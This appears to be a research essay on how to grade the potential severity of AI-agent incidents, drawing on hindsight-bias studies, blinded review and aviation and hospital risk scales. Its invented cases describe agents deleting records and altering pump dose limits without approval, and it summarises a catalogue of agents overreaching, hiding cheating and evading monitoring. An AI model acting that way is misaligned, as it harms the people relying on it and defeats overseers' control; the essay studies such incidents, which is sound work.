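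The closest match to a halted event is a bad choice that ended well by luck. After a lucky success of the worse tool, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note, so the lesson made almost no difference. But these models could see from a log of at least 180 runs of each tool that the success was lucky. A coder reading about an agent that someone stopped has no such log of how often the agent disobeys or how often the safeguard works. The models also chose tools rather than grading severity, so this is only indirect evidence about severity coding.

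### Endings a model already knows

Removing the outcome from a report won't hide it from a model that learned it in training. For example, Replit's deleted database was in the news in July 2025, so a model trained on later news may know that the rollback worked.

Researchers who use language models to study past events call this lookahead bias. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) found it when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies. *DatedGPT*, a poster by Yan and Tang, describes an example in which a model predicting companies' risks for 2020 from their 2019 earnings calls mentioned COVID-19 in 6.8% of its outputs, although the term did not exist in 2019.

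A date alone can trigger a model's knowledge of what happened next. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models economic data as published at the time, with or without the date, and asked for forecasts. In all six models from 2026, adding the date made forecasts for crisis months gloomier relative to those for calm months. The same happened in four of the five models from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure. When Jia put a wrong date on the data, the gloominess of the forecasts tended to match that date. By analogy, the name of an agent or company might trigger a model's knowledge of how a famous AI incident ended.

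Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training seems to work poorly. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *ExAnte* that models often drew on later events despite instructions to respect a cutoff date. Jia cites earlier work in which hiding companies' names did not remove the advantage of knowing the future. Jhang's results differ, perhaps because Jhang's models had just read the outcome and could identify what to ignore, which is harder with knowledge from training.

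The problem should be worst when a new model regrades old incidents, which MIT plans to do with its full set of reports. MIT told the human reviewers in its pilot to ignore anything they already knew about an incident, an instruction that may not be enough for a model. Prior knowledge could make a grade of actual severity more accurate, for example if a death came to light after the reports appeared. But readers could no longer trace the grade to the reports, and accuracy would improve more for famous incidents than for obscure ones.

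One way to catch such leaks is to search a model's written reasons for facts it should not have. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checks each claim separately and gives more weight to those that affected the decision. MIT's tool stores a short justification for each classification, so MIT staff could check the justifications for facts missing from the reports. They would still miss knowledge that changed a grade but did not appear in the justification, much as the Dutch supervisors' comments rarely mentioned what happened to the patient.

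None of these experiments had a model grade the severity of the same AI incident with different endings. Such a test would be easier to run on models than on people. Baron and Hershey's students could remember their first rating when they saw the second ending, but a model in a new session has no record of the other version, so the same model can grade both. The incidents should be invented or newer than the model's training data, because a model given a rewritten version of the Replit case might grade the original ending instead.

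## Hiding the outcome and the publicity from coders

Coders who don't know how an event ended can't be influenced by the ending when they grade it. But they may guess the hidden outcome, and they need to know it at some point to grade actual severity. The evidence on how well blinding and staged disclosure work comes from medicine, forensic science and prosecutors' offices, so applying it to AI incidents is an inference.

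### Ratings by people who read no ending

The bypass experiments had no group that read the case without an outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch physicians and randomly assigned each physician to read a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. The physicians rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

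| Case, with the preset quality of care | Rated adequate: bad ending, none, good | Estimated chance of a bad ending: bad ending, none, good |
|---|---|---|
| Headache, excellent | No significant difference | 8%, 7%, 7% |
| Abdominal pain, good | 44%, 84%, 88% | 32%, 15%, 20% |
| Trauma, below average | 9%, 31%, 43% | 44%, 32%, 32% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5%, 8%, 24% | 62%, 49%, 38% |

When the care was good, the bad outcome accounted for nearly all the difference in ratings, and physicians who read no outcome rated the care much like those who read a good one. When the care was poor, a good outcome made physicians more lenient. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a rating of 8% can't fall far and one of 84% can't rise far. The estimated chances have more room to move, and in the chest pain case they moved about equally in both directions.

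An event in which an agent ignored its instructions but was halted looks most like the chest pain case, since both combine poor conduct with a harmless ending. If the comparison holds, hiding the ending would raise the grades of such events. The confidence intervals for 8% and 24% overlap slightly, so this reading of one case is tentative.

It is also hard to predict in which cases knowing the outcome will bias judgments. Banham-Hall and Stevens found a clear effect in a headache case and none in a chest pain case, according to *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* on the medical blog St Emlyn's. Plaum found the reverse. It is therefore not safe to hide outcomes from coders only for the events that look vulnerable to bias.

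### Keeping coders from guessing

Blinding fails if coders can work out what is missing. Williams, Hill and colleagues (2015) measured this in a British trial of prostate cancer screening, reported in *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee*. Medical reviewers had to decide whether each man had died of the disease, without being told whether the trial had invited him for screening. Researchers summarised each man's records, leaving out words such as "screening", and the reviewers then guessed whether he had been invited and explained why.

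The explanations showed which details revealed each man's group, so researchers stopped describing how each man first came to a doctor, replaced exact dates with months and left out many routine test results.

| Reviewers' guess | Earlier rules: screening group, control group | Later rules: screening group, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 21%, 2% | 9%, 6% |
| Control | 46%, 68% | 46%, 46% |
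| Unsure | 33%, 30% | 45%, 48% |

Under the later rules, guesses about a man's group were almost unrelated to his real group. Reviewers rated the summaries just as highly as before (8.7 out of 10) and were equally confident in their verdicts, so the extra cuts don't seem to have removed much that reviewers needed. The two periods covered different deaths, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

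*Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery with perinatal death* (Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues, 2019) is a Norwegian audit that partly hid outcomes from its reviewers. One obstetrician wrote case summaries that left out whether the baby had lived, and two outside obstetricians judged the care and predicted the outcome. They then met two colleagues who knew the outcomes, and all four agreed on a verdict. They found suboptimal care in 7 of 19 hospital births that ended in death and 2 of 29 in which the baby survived. The care may have been worse in the births that ended in death, but because the verdicts were joint, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the two reviewers who knew the outcomes. Blinded coders therefore need to record their ratings before anyone discusses the case.

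A language model may also detect clues that people miss. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, removed signs of race from police reports at an American district attorney's office. They then tested how well a person or a model could still identify cases with a Black suspect, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A person reading the redacted reports scored 0.65 to 0.70, little better than the 0.63 a model scored from the alleged offence alone. A machine-learning model given the redacted reports and basic case details scored 0.75.

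### What happens when the ending is revealed

Forensic scientists have a procedure, called linear sequential unmasking, for handling information that examiners need but that could bias them. *Biased and Biasing* describes an examiner starting with the evidence and seeing the suspect's details or anyone's theory of the crime only afterwards. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that orders all the material by how biasing, objective and relevant it is.

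Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, tested two orders of presenting evidence to 252 people recruited through an American forensic pathology organisation. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs of four gunshot deaths, plus a background story and scene photographs that suggested either suicide or homicide. Participants gave a decision after each stage and couldn't change the first. The table totals their answers across the four deaths.

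| Order of information | First decision: suicide, homicide | Final decision: suicide, homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Autopsy, then suicide story | 18, 66 | 94, 5 |
| Suicide story, then autopsy | 69, 7 | 59, 20 |
| Autopsy, then homicide story | 16, 76 | 6, 99 |
| Homicide story, then autopsy | 1, 95 | 4, 82 |

Reading the autopsy first did not keep the story from influencing the final decision. When the suicide story came last, 68% of all final decisions, including "undetermined" and other answers, were suicide, compared with 45% when it came first. For the homicide story, 80% were homicide when it came last and 59% when it came first. People seem to have given most weight to whatever they read last, which in staged disclosure is the outcome.

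Some of those changes were reasonable, since a wound can't always show who fired the gun. Almost half of the possible answers are also missing. Still, the results suggest that a database should keep the first grade permanently rather than replace it with the final one.

Asking coders who know the outcome how they would have rated the incident without knowing it is a poor substitute for hiding it. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, although their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it was went down.

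Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested a two-stage review on prosecutors' real cases. Prosecutors recorded a provisional decision from the redacted report, read the full file a day or two later and had to explain any change to their decision. They changed 144 of 416 decisions, 95 from charging to dismissing and 49 from dismissing to charging. The procedure had no clear effect on charging rates, but the office had shown little sign of racial bias beforehand, so there was not much bias to correct.

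The researchers suggest that the rule about explanations may have led unsure prosecutors to choose "charge" at first, to avoid having to justify a later move from dismissal to charging. Severity coders might likewise start with a safe middle grade, or stick to their first grade to avoid writing an explanation. Asking coders for a one-sentence explanation, whether or not they change the grade, would remove that incentive.

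California has required this kind of review since January 2025. The same prosecutor must evaluate a case twice, first redacted and then in full, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Penal Code 741 and Race Blind Charging by Prosecutors* (2024). A randomised trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, with 34,380 planned cases under blind review and 14,620 without it, should give much better evidence on whether the method changes decisions.

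### Warnings and imagined endings

Telling coders about outcome bias would be much less work than hiding the outcome and the publicity, but probably wouldn't be enough, because Fischhoff's students failed to ignore the outcomes even when he asked them to.

Training has a mixed record with other biases. In *Is knowledge the key?* (2021), a pilot study of how teams design software, a simple presentation on biases did not help. The follow-up, *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), replaced it with a workshop on specific techniques. Participants then showed significantly less anchoring (sticking too closely to a first idea) and optimism bias. Confirmation bias also fell, but not significantly. Neither study tested outcome bias, but their results suggest that coders need to practise a technique, not just hear about the bias.

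One such technique is to imagine other endings. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports Hirt and Markman's finding that considering any alternative outcome helped about as much as considering the opposite one, but describes the evidence in clinical reasoning as limited. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests the technique may help because people split the difference between the endings, or because they become less certain and move towards the middle. Either would be a problem for severity grades, because a halted event that deserves a 5 and a trivial one that deserves a 1 could both end up with a 3.

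### A staged procedure for AI incidents

The findings above suggest a procedure with two people, an editor who knows the ending and a coder who doesn't.

1. The editor writes an account that stops at the moment before someone or something halted the event. It leaves out headlines, view counts and company statements, but keeps any facts in them about permissions and safeguards.
2. The coder grades potential severity on the database's scale, records a level of confidence, and guesses how the event ended and why. The database locks these answers.
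3. The editor reveals the ending, and the coder grades actual severity in a separate field.
4. The coder may revise the potential grade, but must name the new fact that justifies the change. The database keeps both grades.

Hindsight can also bias the editor, who may select the facts that pointed to a disaster after learning that an agent caused one. It would help to use fixed headings, such as instructions, permissions, speed, backups and people able to intervene. Williams and colleagues used five standard sections, and a urologist checked a random fifth of each researcher's summaries against the medical records.

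In an invented case, a housing association tells an agent to list duplicate tenant records and wait for approval. The agent instead starts deleting records and removes 5,200 of 52,000 in two minutes. The story spreads under the headline "Rogue AI wipes tenants' files", a post about it gets 3 million views, and the association says its safeguards worked.

The editor's account ends after two minutes, with the agent still deleting records. At its current speed, the agent needed another 18 minutes to finish. The editor writes that the agent had permission to delete every record, with no limit on the number of deletions, and that one administrator on duty could revoke its access. There was also a nightly backup that the agent couldn't reach but that nobody had tested for a year. The coder rates the potential severity 4 out of 5 with medium confidence, mainly because of the untested backup, and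 guesses that someone stopped the agent.

The editor then reveals that the administrator happened to have the tenant table open for another job, saw rows disappearing and cut off the agent. The backup restored everything within an hour. The coder grades actual severity as 1 and wants to lower the potential grade to 3.

"The backup worked, and it existed before the agent started" is an acceptable reason for lowering the potential grade, because the first account lacked that information. "No tenant lost anything" would not be acceptable, because it only repeats the outcome. Nor would "the administrator caught it", because the administrator had the right table open by luck. The record shows a first potential grade of 4, a revised one of 3, the reason for the change, and an actual grade of 1.

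A coder can give a good reason for revising a grade and still be influenced by the outcome, as the Dutch supervisors' feedback on trainees suggests. A database's staff could check a sample of revisions by giving a third coder the original account and the new fact, here the working backup, without saying how the incident ended. If third coders usually reach the revised grade too, the facts justify the changes.

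### Obstacles

People often know about an event only because of how it ended. Coders will guess that an agent in an incident database did something bad, and if the database mostly holds disasters, they will guess a disaster. Mixing halted events, completed ones and a few invented ones would make guessing harder. The editor must also cut the accounts of completed events at a point comparable to where the halted ones stop, such as partway through a deletion, or coders will be able to tell the ending from where the account stops. These steps do not recover halted events that nobody reported.

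Replacing the names of people, companies and products with labels helps with lesser-known events, but coders will still recognise famous ones. Most people who follow AI would recognise an agent deleting a safety director's inbox. California's law offers a partial solution by requiring prosecutors to record why they couldn't put a case through blind review (Counsel Stack reproduces the text). A database could ask coders whether they recognised an event, pass it to someone else if they did, and mark the grade as unblinded if nobody suitable is left. It should treat language models the same way if they learned the outcome in training.

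Cutting text can remove evidence about barriers. A company statement may be the only source for what an agent had permission to do, as with Kiro, so deleting the whole statement leaves the coder's first grade less well informed. A list of harms like the one in MIT's pipeline would also omit barriers. The editor should separate "the agent's role was broader than intended" from "the impact was extremely limited" and keep only the first. If they can't be separated, coders can learn about the agent's permissions when the outcome is revealed and give them as a reason for revising the grade.

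Even careful masking may not fully hide a report's source. In *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports*, an independent data handler masked hospital incident reports before two reviewers scored them, but the researchers acknowledge that the layout of some reports could still reveal which ones came from the new AI tool.

The last obstacle is the staff time and money required. The San Diego Police Department expects blind charging to take prosecutors significantly more time, and the law provided no extra money. Reading a record can be quick. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* (Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2013), nurses took a median of three or eight minutes per hospital record, depending on the method, and physicians took between four and eight minutes for the second review. Writing an account that leaves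 out the outcome and publicity would probably take longer. If the whole procedure added 40 minutes per incident, 750 incidents would take an extra 500 hours.

Staged disclosure for only a random tenth of the 750 incidents would take 50 hours and give an estimate of how far ordinary grades differ from blind ones. McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used a sample in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, where two doctors independently reviewed at least 10% of the records in each prison. Language models could also write the first draft of the cut account. Stanford Impact Labs' *Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging* describes plans to use them for redaction across many prosecutors' offices.

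### A test on AI incident coders

Database managers could test whether they need to hide the outcome and publicity from coders by running Plaum's experiment on AI incidents. Each event would have six versions, which combine a harmless ending, a harmful ending or no ending with signs of high or low publicity. The managers would assign the versions to coders at random. Every coder would grade potential severity, and those who read an ending would also grade actual severity.

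Grades for actual severity should differ between the harmless and harmful versions, which checks that coders read the ending, but grades for potential severity should be the same. If the potential severity grades differ, comparing them with grades from the group that saw no ending shows whether coders underrate halted events, overrate disasters or both. The study should use events that wider attention would not make more harmful, so that publicity has no legitimate effect on either grade.

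The number of coders needed depends on the size of the bias. To have an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

For a medium effect of *d* = 0.5, this gives 63 coders per group, or 64 with a correction for small samples. For *d* = 0.77, the effect in the 2023 bypass experiment when the patient made the decision, it gives about 27. With three groups, one for each ending, the totals are 192 and 81. Plaum and colleagues calculated a minimum of 162 for their study.

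Testing the effect of publicity doesn't require more coders. Half of the 192 coders would see high publicity and half low, and two groups of 96 are enough to detect an effect size of about 0.4. Testing whether publicity matters more after a harmless ending would take a larger study. Comparing all three pairs of endings would also take more coders, because the stricter threshold used to limit false positives raises the requirement from 64 to about 85 per group.

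Few databases have 192 coders, but each coder can grade several events, as in the study by van Sassen and colleagues. Comparing a coder's grades with that same coder's other grades cancels out how strict the person is in general. If ρ is the share of the variation in grades of the same event that comes from general strictness, and each coder grades k events with each ending, the total number of coders needed to compare two endings is roughly

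N = 15.7(1 − ρ) / (k d²)

Suppose each coder grades twelve events, four with each ending, and ρ is 0.3. For *d* = 0.5, N is then 11, or about 13 after correcting for the small number of coders. No coder would see the same event twice, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer, and the analysis would have to account for some events being more serious than others.

That figure is based on the assumption that the ending affects all coders equally, which is unlikely, so 30 would be safer. But more coders can't make up for too few events. Plaum's headache case showed no effect, and a test using only events like it would wrongly suggest that a database's coders were unbiased.

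## Structured scales for what could have happened

Coders who aren't told how an incident ended need something other than the outcome to grade. Aviation analysts face this problem daily, because most safety reports describe flights that landed safely, and a scale of actual harm would give nearly all of those reports the lowest grade. Their scales, and a similar one from American hospitals, were not designed for AI agents, so applying them to AI incidents is an extrapolation.

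### Event Risk Classification

A working group of airline safety staff, Airline Risk Management Solutions, developed Event Risk Classification (ERC) from 2007. *Operational Risk Assessment* (Nisula, 2009) explains it with a fictitious landing in which an aircraft with 110 passengers almost runs off the end of the runway because a maintenance error has weakened its brakes. The only damage is a few blown tyres.

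Older methods asked analysts for the event's severity and likelihood. Nisula objects that neither word has a clear meaning here. Severity could refer to the blown tyres, to an overrun with some injuries, or to a crash that killed everyone. Likelihood could refer to the same maintenance error, another near-overrun or an actual overrun. ERC has two narrower questions:

1. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most probable outcome?
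2. How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

The analyst keeps the crew, weather and runway as they were that day and ignores how often such events happen. The analyst also doesn't count barriers that had already failed. The two answers give an index.

| Most probable accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
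| Catastrophic: aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nisula judges that the landing would most probably have ended in a slow overrun with injuries but not multiple deaths, which counts as a major accident. Only luck or favourable conditions kept the aircraft on the runway, so the barriers were "not effective". This gives an index of 500, which is high enough for an immediate investigation. A net at the end of the runway would have counted as a barrier.

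The working group took the steps between rows from insurance data, in which losses from the three classes of accident had a ratio of roughly 1 to 5 to 25. The columns can be read as probabilities. If "not effective" means that an accident was certain, "minimal" implies a chance of about one in five, "limited" one in 25 and "effective" one in 50. The index is therefore roughly a single term, *p* × *L*, of the weighted sum for potential severity.

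Keeping only one term can leave out most of the sum. Of the two worse endings in the invented inbox case, losing most of the inbox was more likely but contributed only 3 of the 13.6 units, while losing everything contributed 10. Nisula accepts this kind of omission because ERC is a quick first sort of incoming reports, and problems that keep turning up get a fuller risk assessment later.

### The European scheme and its arithmetic

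European law requires a more detailed version. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) defines a score for the risk of an event "and not its actual outcome". Since January 2023, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) has required aviation authorities to review scores against this scheme and correct them if necessary. Pelchen-Medwed, in *ERCS can it help to identify incidents for further investigation*, notes that only the authorities have to use the scheme. They can convert the ERC scores that airlines send them.

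The analyst first chooses the most likely type of accident from a list of ten, which includes a mid-air collision, a loss of control, a fire and an "excursion" (the aircraft leaving the runway). The analyst then chooses a category for how many people could have died, which depends mainly on the aircraft's size and whether it was near a populated or high-risk area. The accident type and the category together give a letter.

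| Letter | Possible deaths | Value with no barriers left |
|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | 1,000,000 |
| S | 20 to 100 | 500,000 |
| M | 2 to 19 | 100,000 |
| I | 1 | 10,000 |
| E | None, but possible injuries | 1,000 |

A further letter, A, means that no accident was likely, and its value is always 0.

The analyst then goes through eight barriers in order.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
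| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4. People noticing a danger and acting on it | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems, and people's response to them | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including "providence" | 1 |
| 8. Low energy (only for excursions, ground damage and injuries) | 1 |

One of these barriers stopped the event. It counts, and so does any later barrier that was still in place. Earlier barriers count for nothing, because they did not prevent the accident, and neither do barriers that failed or were irrelevant. If *W* is the sum of the weights that count,

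barrier score *b* = *W*/2, rounded up

value = value with no barriers left × 10^(−*b*)

The regulation does not score Nisula's landing, but its steps can be applied to it. The accident type is an excursion. The aircraft could carry more than 100 passengers, but the highest category for excursions is 20 to 100 deaths, so the letter is S. If luck stopped the aircraft, barrier 7 counts for 1, and low energy may add another 1. *W* is therefore 1 or 2, and *b* is 1 in both cases, so the score is S1, with a value of 50,000.

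An analyst who thinks the pilots saved the aircraft by braking hard would count barriers 6, 7 and 8, so *W* would be 3 and the score S2, with a value of 5,000. Both scores are in the red zone, which covers X0 to X2, S0 to S2, M0, M1 and I0. The analysts' risk values would differ by a factor of ten, but they would give the incident the same priority.

The scheme can give a harmless event the same value as a fatal one. An accident that killed one person (I0) and an event two barrier points away from killing more than 100 (X2) both have a value of 10,000. A scale of actual harm would rate the fatal accident far higher.

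### Two grades for a fall in the shower

The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a matrix for ranking events in hospitals. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, when an event harms a patient, staff grade it by the patient's actual condition. They grade a near miss by a reasonable worst case. For example, they rate an interrupted suicide attempt as catastrophic because the worst case is death.

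These two rules leave a gap for an event that did a little harm and nearly did a lot, and CSET's first taxonomy has much the same gap. The Betsy Lehman Center's *How to Use a Safety Assessment Code Matrix* fills it with an example. A patient slid off a shower chair and hit his face, hip and shoulder, but X-rays found no fractures. The actual severity was minor, but the potential severity was catastrophic because the likeliest worst case in similar past falls was a lethal injury. The higher of the two grades normally applies.

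On the second axis, staff estimate how often such an event is likely to happen, from several times a year to once in 5 to 30 years. Unlike aviation's second axis, this one does not rate barriers separately. In the example, the evaluator hesitated between "occasional" and "uncommon" and chose "occasional" to be cautious. The fall got a 3, the top score, which led to a full investigation of its causes. Nisula warns against building frequency into the grade of a single event, because anyone who later adds up the grades counts frequency twice.

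The VA National Center for Patient Safety says close calls receive the same scrutiny as events that injure someone. Its *Root Cause Analysis* explains that an event's score on the matrix can lead to a full analysis even when nobody was hurt.

By contrast, the New Zealand Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2019–20* (2019) puts near misses, events without injury and events that only required more care in the lowest class, so the shower fall would belong there. The Commission's *Hospital and specialist services Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2023* (2023) lets reviewers change the final rating because of the harm a patient experienced, but not because of how much the hospital learned. Either code is reasonable for its purpose, but comparing "severe" events in the two countries would be meaningless.

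### Conduct as a separate grade

An agent's conduct can have its own grade, as with the false police tip. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection).

The overreach and deception scores each have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from conduct within the bounds of the task, through getting around routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each case within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same, and deception by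 how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably.

These scores don't measure damage. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own capability tests, where an agent that cheats and hides it may score high for deception without harming anyone. An agent that wipes a company's records by mistake could score low on both.

METR's tiers resemble the second question in aviation's ERC, since both concern what could have stopped the event. But the tiers are based on what kind of oversight would have been enough, whether or not anyone had it in place, while the ERC question is about which barriers were there that day. An agent whose owner had no monitoring at all could therefore get a low METR tier and a high ERC index.

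In 25 of the 44 cases, METR found elements of both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. METR cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases. The better an agent is at deception, the less likely its case is to be in the catalogue, so the catalogue provides the weakest evidence about the highest levels of its scale.

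### Grading a stopped agent

The ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency, warns that ERC was not designed for use outside aviation and that each kind of organisation needs its own model of barriers. ERC needs little adaptation for a hypothetical hospital case, because the possible harm is injury and death.

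A hospital pharmacy asks an agent to list errors in the file that sets the highest dose its infusion pumps will accept, and to wait for a pharmacist's approval before changing anything. The agent edits the file without approval and starts sending it to the hospital's 80 pumps. One of its edits raises the limit for a strong opioid tenfold. Twelve pumps have the new file when a technician, on the ward to repair a printer, notices an unscheduled update and phones the pharmacy. Staff restore the old file within 40 minutes. None of the twelve pumps gives anyone the opioid in that time.

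The actual harm was twelve pumps out of use for 40 minutes, which deserves the lowest grade.

To rate credible harm, a coder has to imagine how the new limit could hurt someone. A nurse would have to enter a wrong rate, say 50 instead of 5, which the pump would previously have rejected. The coder decides that the most probable accident is one fatal overdose, which puts the event in the "major" row.

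The approval step had failed and the technician was there by luck, so neither counts as a barrier. Three barriers remained between the new file and a death. Nurses usually enter the right rate, a second nurse checks every opioid dose, and an alarm sounds if a patient's breathing slows. The coder rates them "limited" because the hospital has never measured how often the second check catches an error. The index is 21.

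The agent's conduct belongs in a separate field. The agent overreached by skipping the approval, but it hid nothing. If it had logged the update under a pharmacist's name, the deception grade would go up. The barrier rating might also get worse, because staff would have needed longer to find the cause of an overdose.

Another coder might choose a different credible ending. The table shows the index for three endings, first with the barrier rating fixed at "limited" and then with a new barrier rating for each ending.

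| Credible ending | Row | Index if barriers stay "limited" | Index with barriers rated again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient becomes drowsy, the alarm sounds and the patient recovers | Minor | 4 | 20 (minimal) |
| One patient dies | Major | 21 | 21 (limited) |
| Several patients die before anyone suspects the pumps | Catastrophic | 102 | 50 (effective) |

With a fixed barrier rating, the choice of ending changes the index by a factor of about 25. Most of that difference disappears if the coder rates the barriers separately for each ending. The alarm doesn't count as a barrier to the first ending, which already includes it. The third ending has an extra barrier, since staff would probably check the pumps after the first death. The difference will seldom shrink this much in real cases, but coders who disagree about the ending may still reach similar grades if each rates the barriers to the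 ending they chose. A form with one field for the worst credible harm and no field for barriers doesn't allow this correction.

### Whether coders would agree

The most direct evidence comes from *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, in which Karanikas and Kaspers (2016) asked ten accident investigators for the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of twelve real aviation events. Agreement was low to moderate. People rating incidents involving AI agents from news stories will probably agree no more than the investigators did.

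ICAO argues in its guidance that ERC is much less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix, because analysts don't have to estimate how likely the event was. Chakib (2021), in *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, makes a similar claim for the European scheme and calls it less prone to bias. Neither source gives figures for agreement between analysts. EU member states had to submit their first reports on the European scheme by 31 March 2026, but the law only requires them to report on its "use" and does not mention agreement.

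Scales of actual harm have reliability problems too. For *Getting the whole story*, two researchers graded the harm described in 101 patient reports and reached a weighted kappa of 0.63, with near misses counted as "no harm". In McFadzean and colleagues' review of English prison records, doctors agreed in 92.9% of cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12 because nearly all the answers were the same. MIT's two reviewers reached 0.31 on the severity of harm in AI incidents. A slightly less reliable scale of potential severity might still be worth having, because even a perfectly reliable scale of actual harm can't identify dangerous near misses.

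Coders seem to agree more when they answer narrow factual questions than when they rate severity. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, two reviewers checked chatbot answers about sedation. Their pooled kappa was 0.90 on a safety checklist, with items such as whether the answer told patients not to drive afterwards, and 0.67 on the severity of made-up statements.

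Australia's transport safety investigators have gone furthest in this direction. Taylor (2021), in *Event Risk Classification (ERC)*, describes how they turned the answers to ERC's questions into fixed rules, so that nobody has to imagine a crash for each report. If a bird strike causes a loss of power in an aircraft with one engine, the rule gives a score of 101, for a major accident with minimal barriers. If the aircraft has more than one engine, the score is 4, for a minor accident with limited barriers.

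Two people who apply the same rule to the same facts will get the same grade, even if the rule is wrong. The Australian rules are based on records of what usually happened in similar events, including more than 11,000 bird strikes on multi-engine aircraft. The AI Incident Database has far fewer cases. A rule such as "permission to delete the backups means no effective barrier" would still make AI grades more consistent, but for now it would be based mostly on judgment.

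Detailed scales also take time to learn. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, has a tool with scored mark sheets. Its guidance, *Risk Analysis Tool*, estimates that investigators need about a day and a half to become fully familiar with them.

### Speculation and inflated grades

A coder with enough imagination can give almost any event a high grade. Each scheme's wording is meant to limit this. Coders grade the "most probable" accident under ERC, the "worst likely" one under European law and a "reasonable worst case" under the VA matrix. The working group behind ERC rejected "worst foreseeable situation", which Nisula thinks tends to mean that everyone dies.

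Under European law, raters have less to imagine, because the size of the aircraft largely determines the number of possible deaths. That should improve agreement, but it also raises grades, since most accidents don't kill everyone on board. An AI database could similarly count the records an agent had permission to delete. Coders could check that number, although it would usually overstate the credible loss.

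Taking the higher of two grades, as the VA does, has a similar effect. Under *Classification of Aviation Event*, from Australia's military aviation authority (DASA), staff grade personal injury, aircraft damage and perceived risk separately, and the highest of the three becomes the overall class. Errors push the highest grade up, as with several posts about one incident. Publishing the separate grades avoids this.

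Barrier ratings are the best protection against inflated grades. In the European scheme, an event that could have killed more than 100 people scores 1,000,000 if no barriers were left and 0.001 if all of them were in place.

This protection depends on how accurately the scheme estimates the strength of the barriers. Each barrier point in the European scheme cuts the value by a factor of ten, and the regulation gives no derivation for the weights. An approval step that works eight times in ten would cut the chance of harm by a factor of five. If coders gave it the same weight as aviation procedures (3), it could lower a grade by a factor of 10 or 100. AI databases that used the European weights would probably give too low a grade to many incidents in which an agent was stopped.

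It is hard to tell from the European scheme's results whether it overstates danger. Werfelman (2018), in *A New Way to Measure*, reports that the EU's aviation safety agency wanted the scheme to give a more accurate view of aviation risks. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that runway excursions accounted for 14 high-risk events in 2015 and 2016, more than six other categories, but caused one fatal accident in ten years. The scheme may have identified a danger early or exaggerated it. A fair test would check whether event types with high scores later cause more accidents per flight. Maintainers of AI databases could run the same test on kinds of agent, but they would need several years of grades and some measure of how much people use each kind.

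Grading errors matter more when someone adds up the grades. Raising one event from S2 to S1 adds 45,000 to the total, as much as 90 events at S3, so one coder's judgment about a single barrier could reverse a trend.

### How the ending gets back in

Barrier ratings can also reintroduce the known outcome into the grade. ERC places an event in the "not effective" column if an accident happened or only luck prevented one. If a patient had died in the pump case, the index would have been 500 instead of 21, even if the agent's actions and the hospital's safeguards had been the same.

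Some of that rise is justified, because a death would show that the second nurse's check and the alarm had both failed. But a check that failed that night might fail only one time in ten. ERC is meant to measure how close an event came to disaster that day, so its users may want the ratings to differ in this way. If a database is meant to compare halted events with completed ones, its coders should rate the barriers as they stood just before the outcome.

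The European scheme has a smaller version of the same problem. It counts "providence" as a barrier with a weight of 1, so a disaster that only luck prevented gets a tenth of the value of one that happened. ERC puts both in the same column, which is better for rating potential severity.

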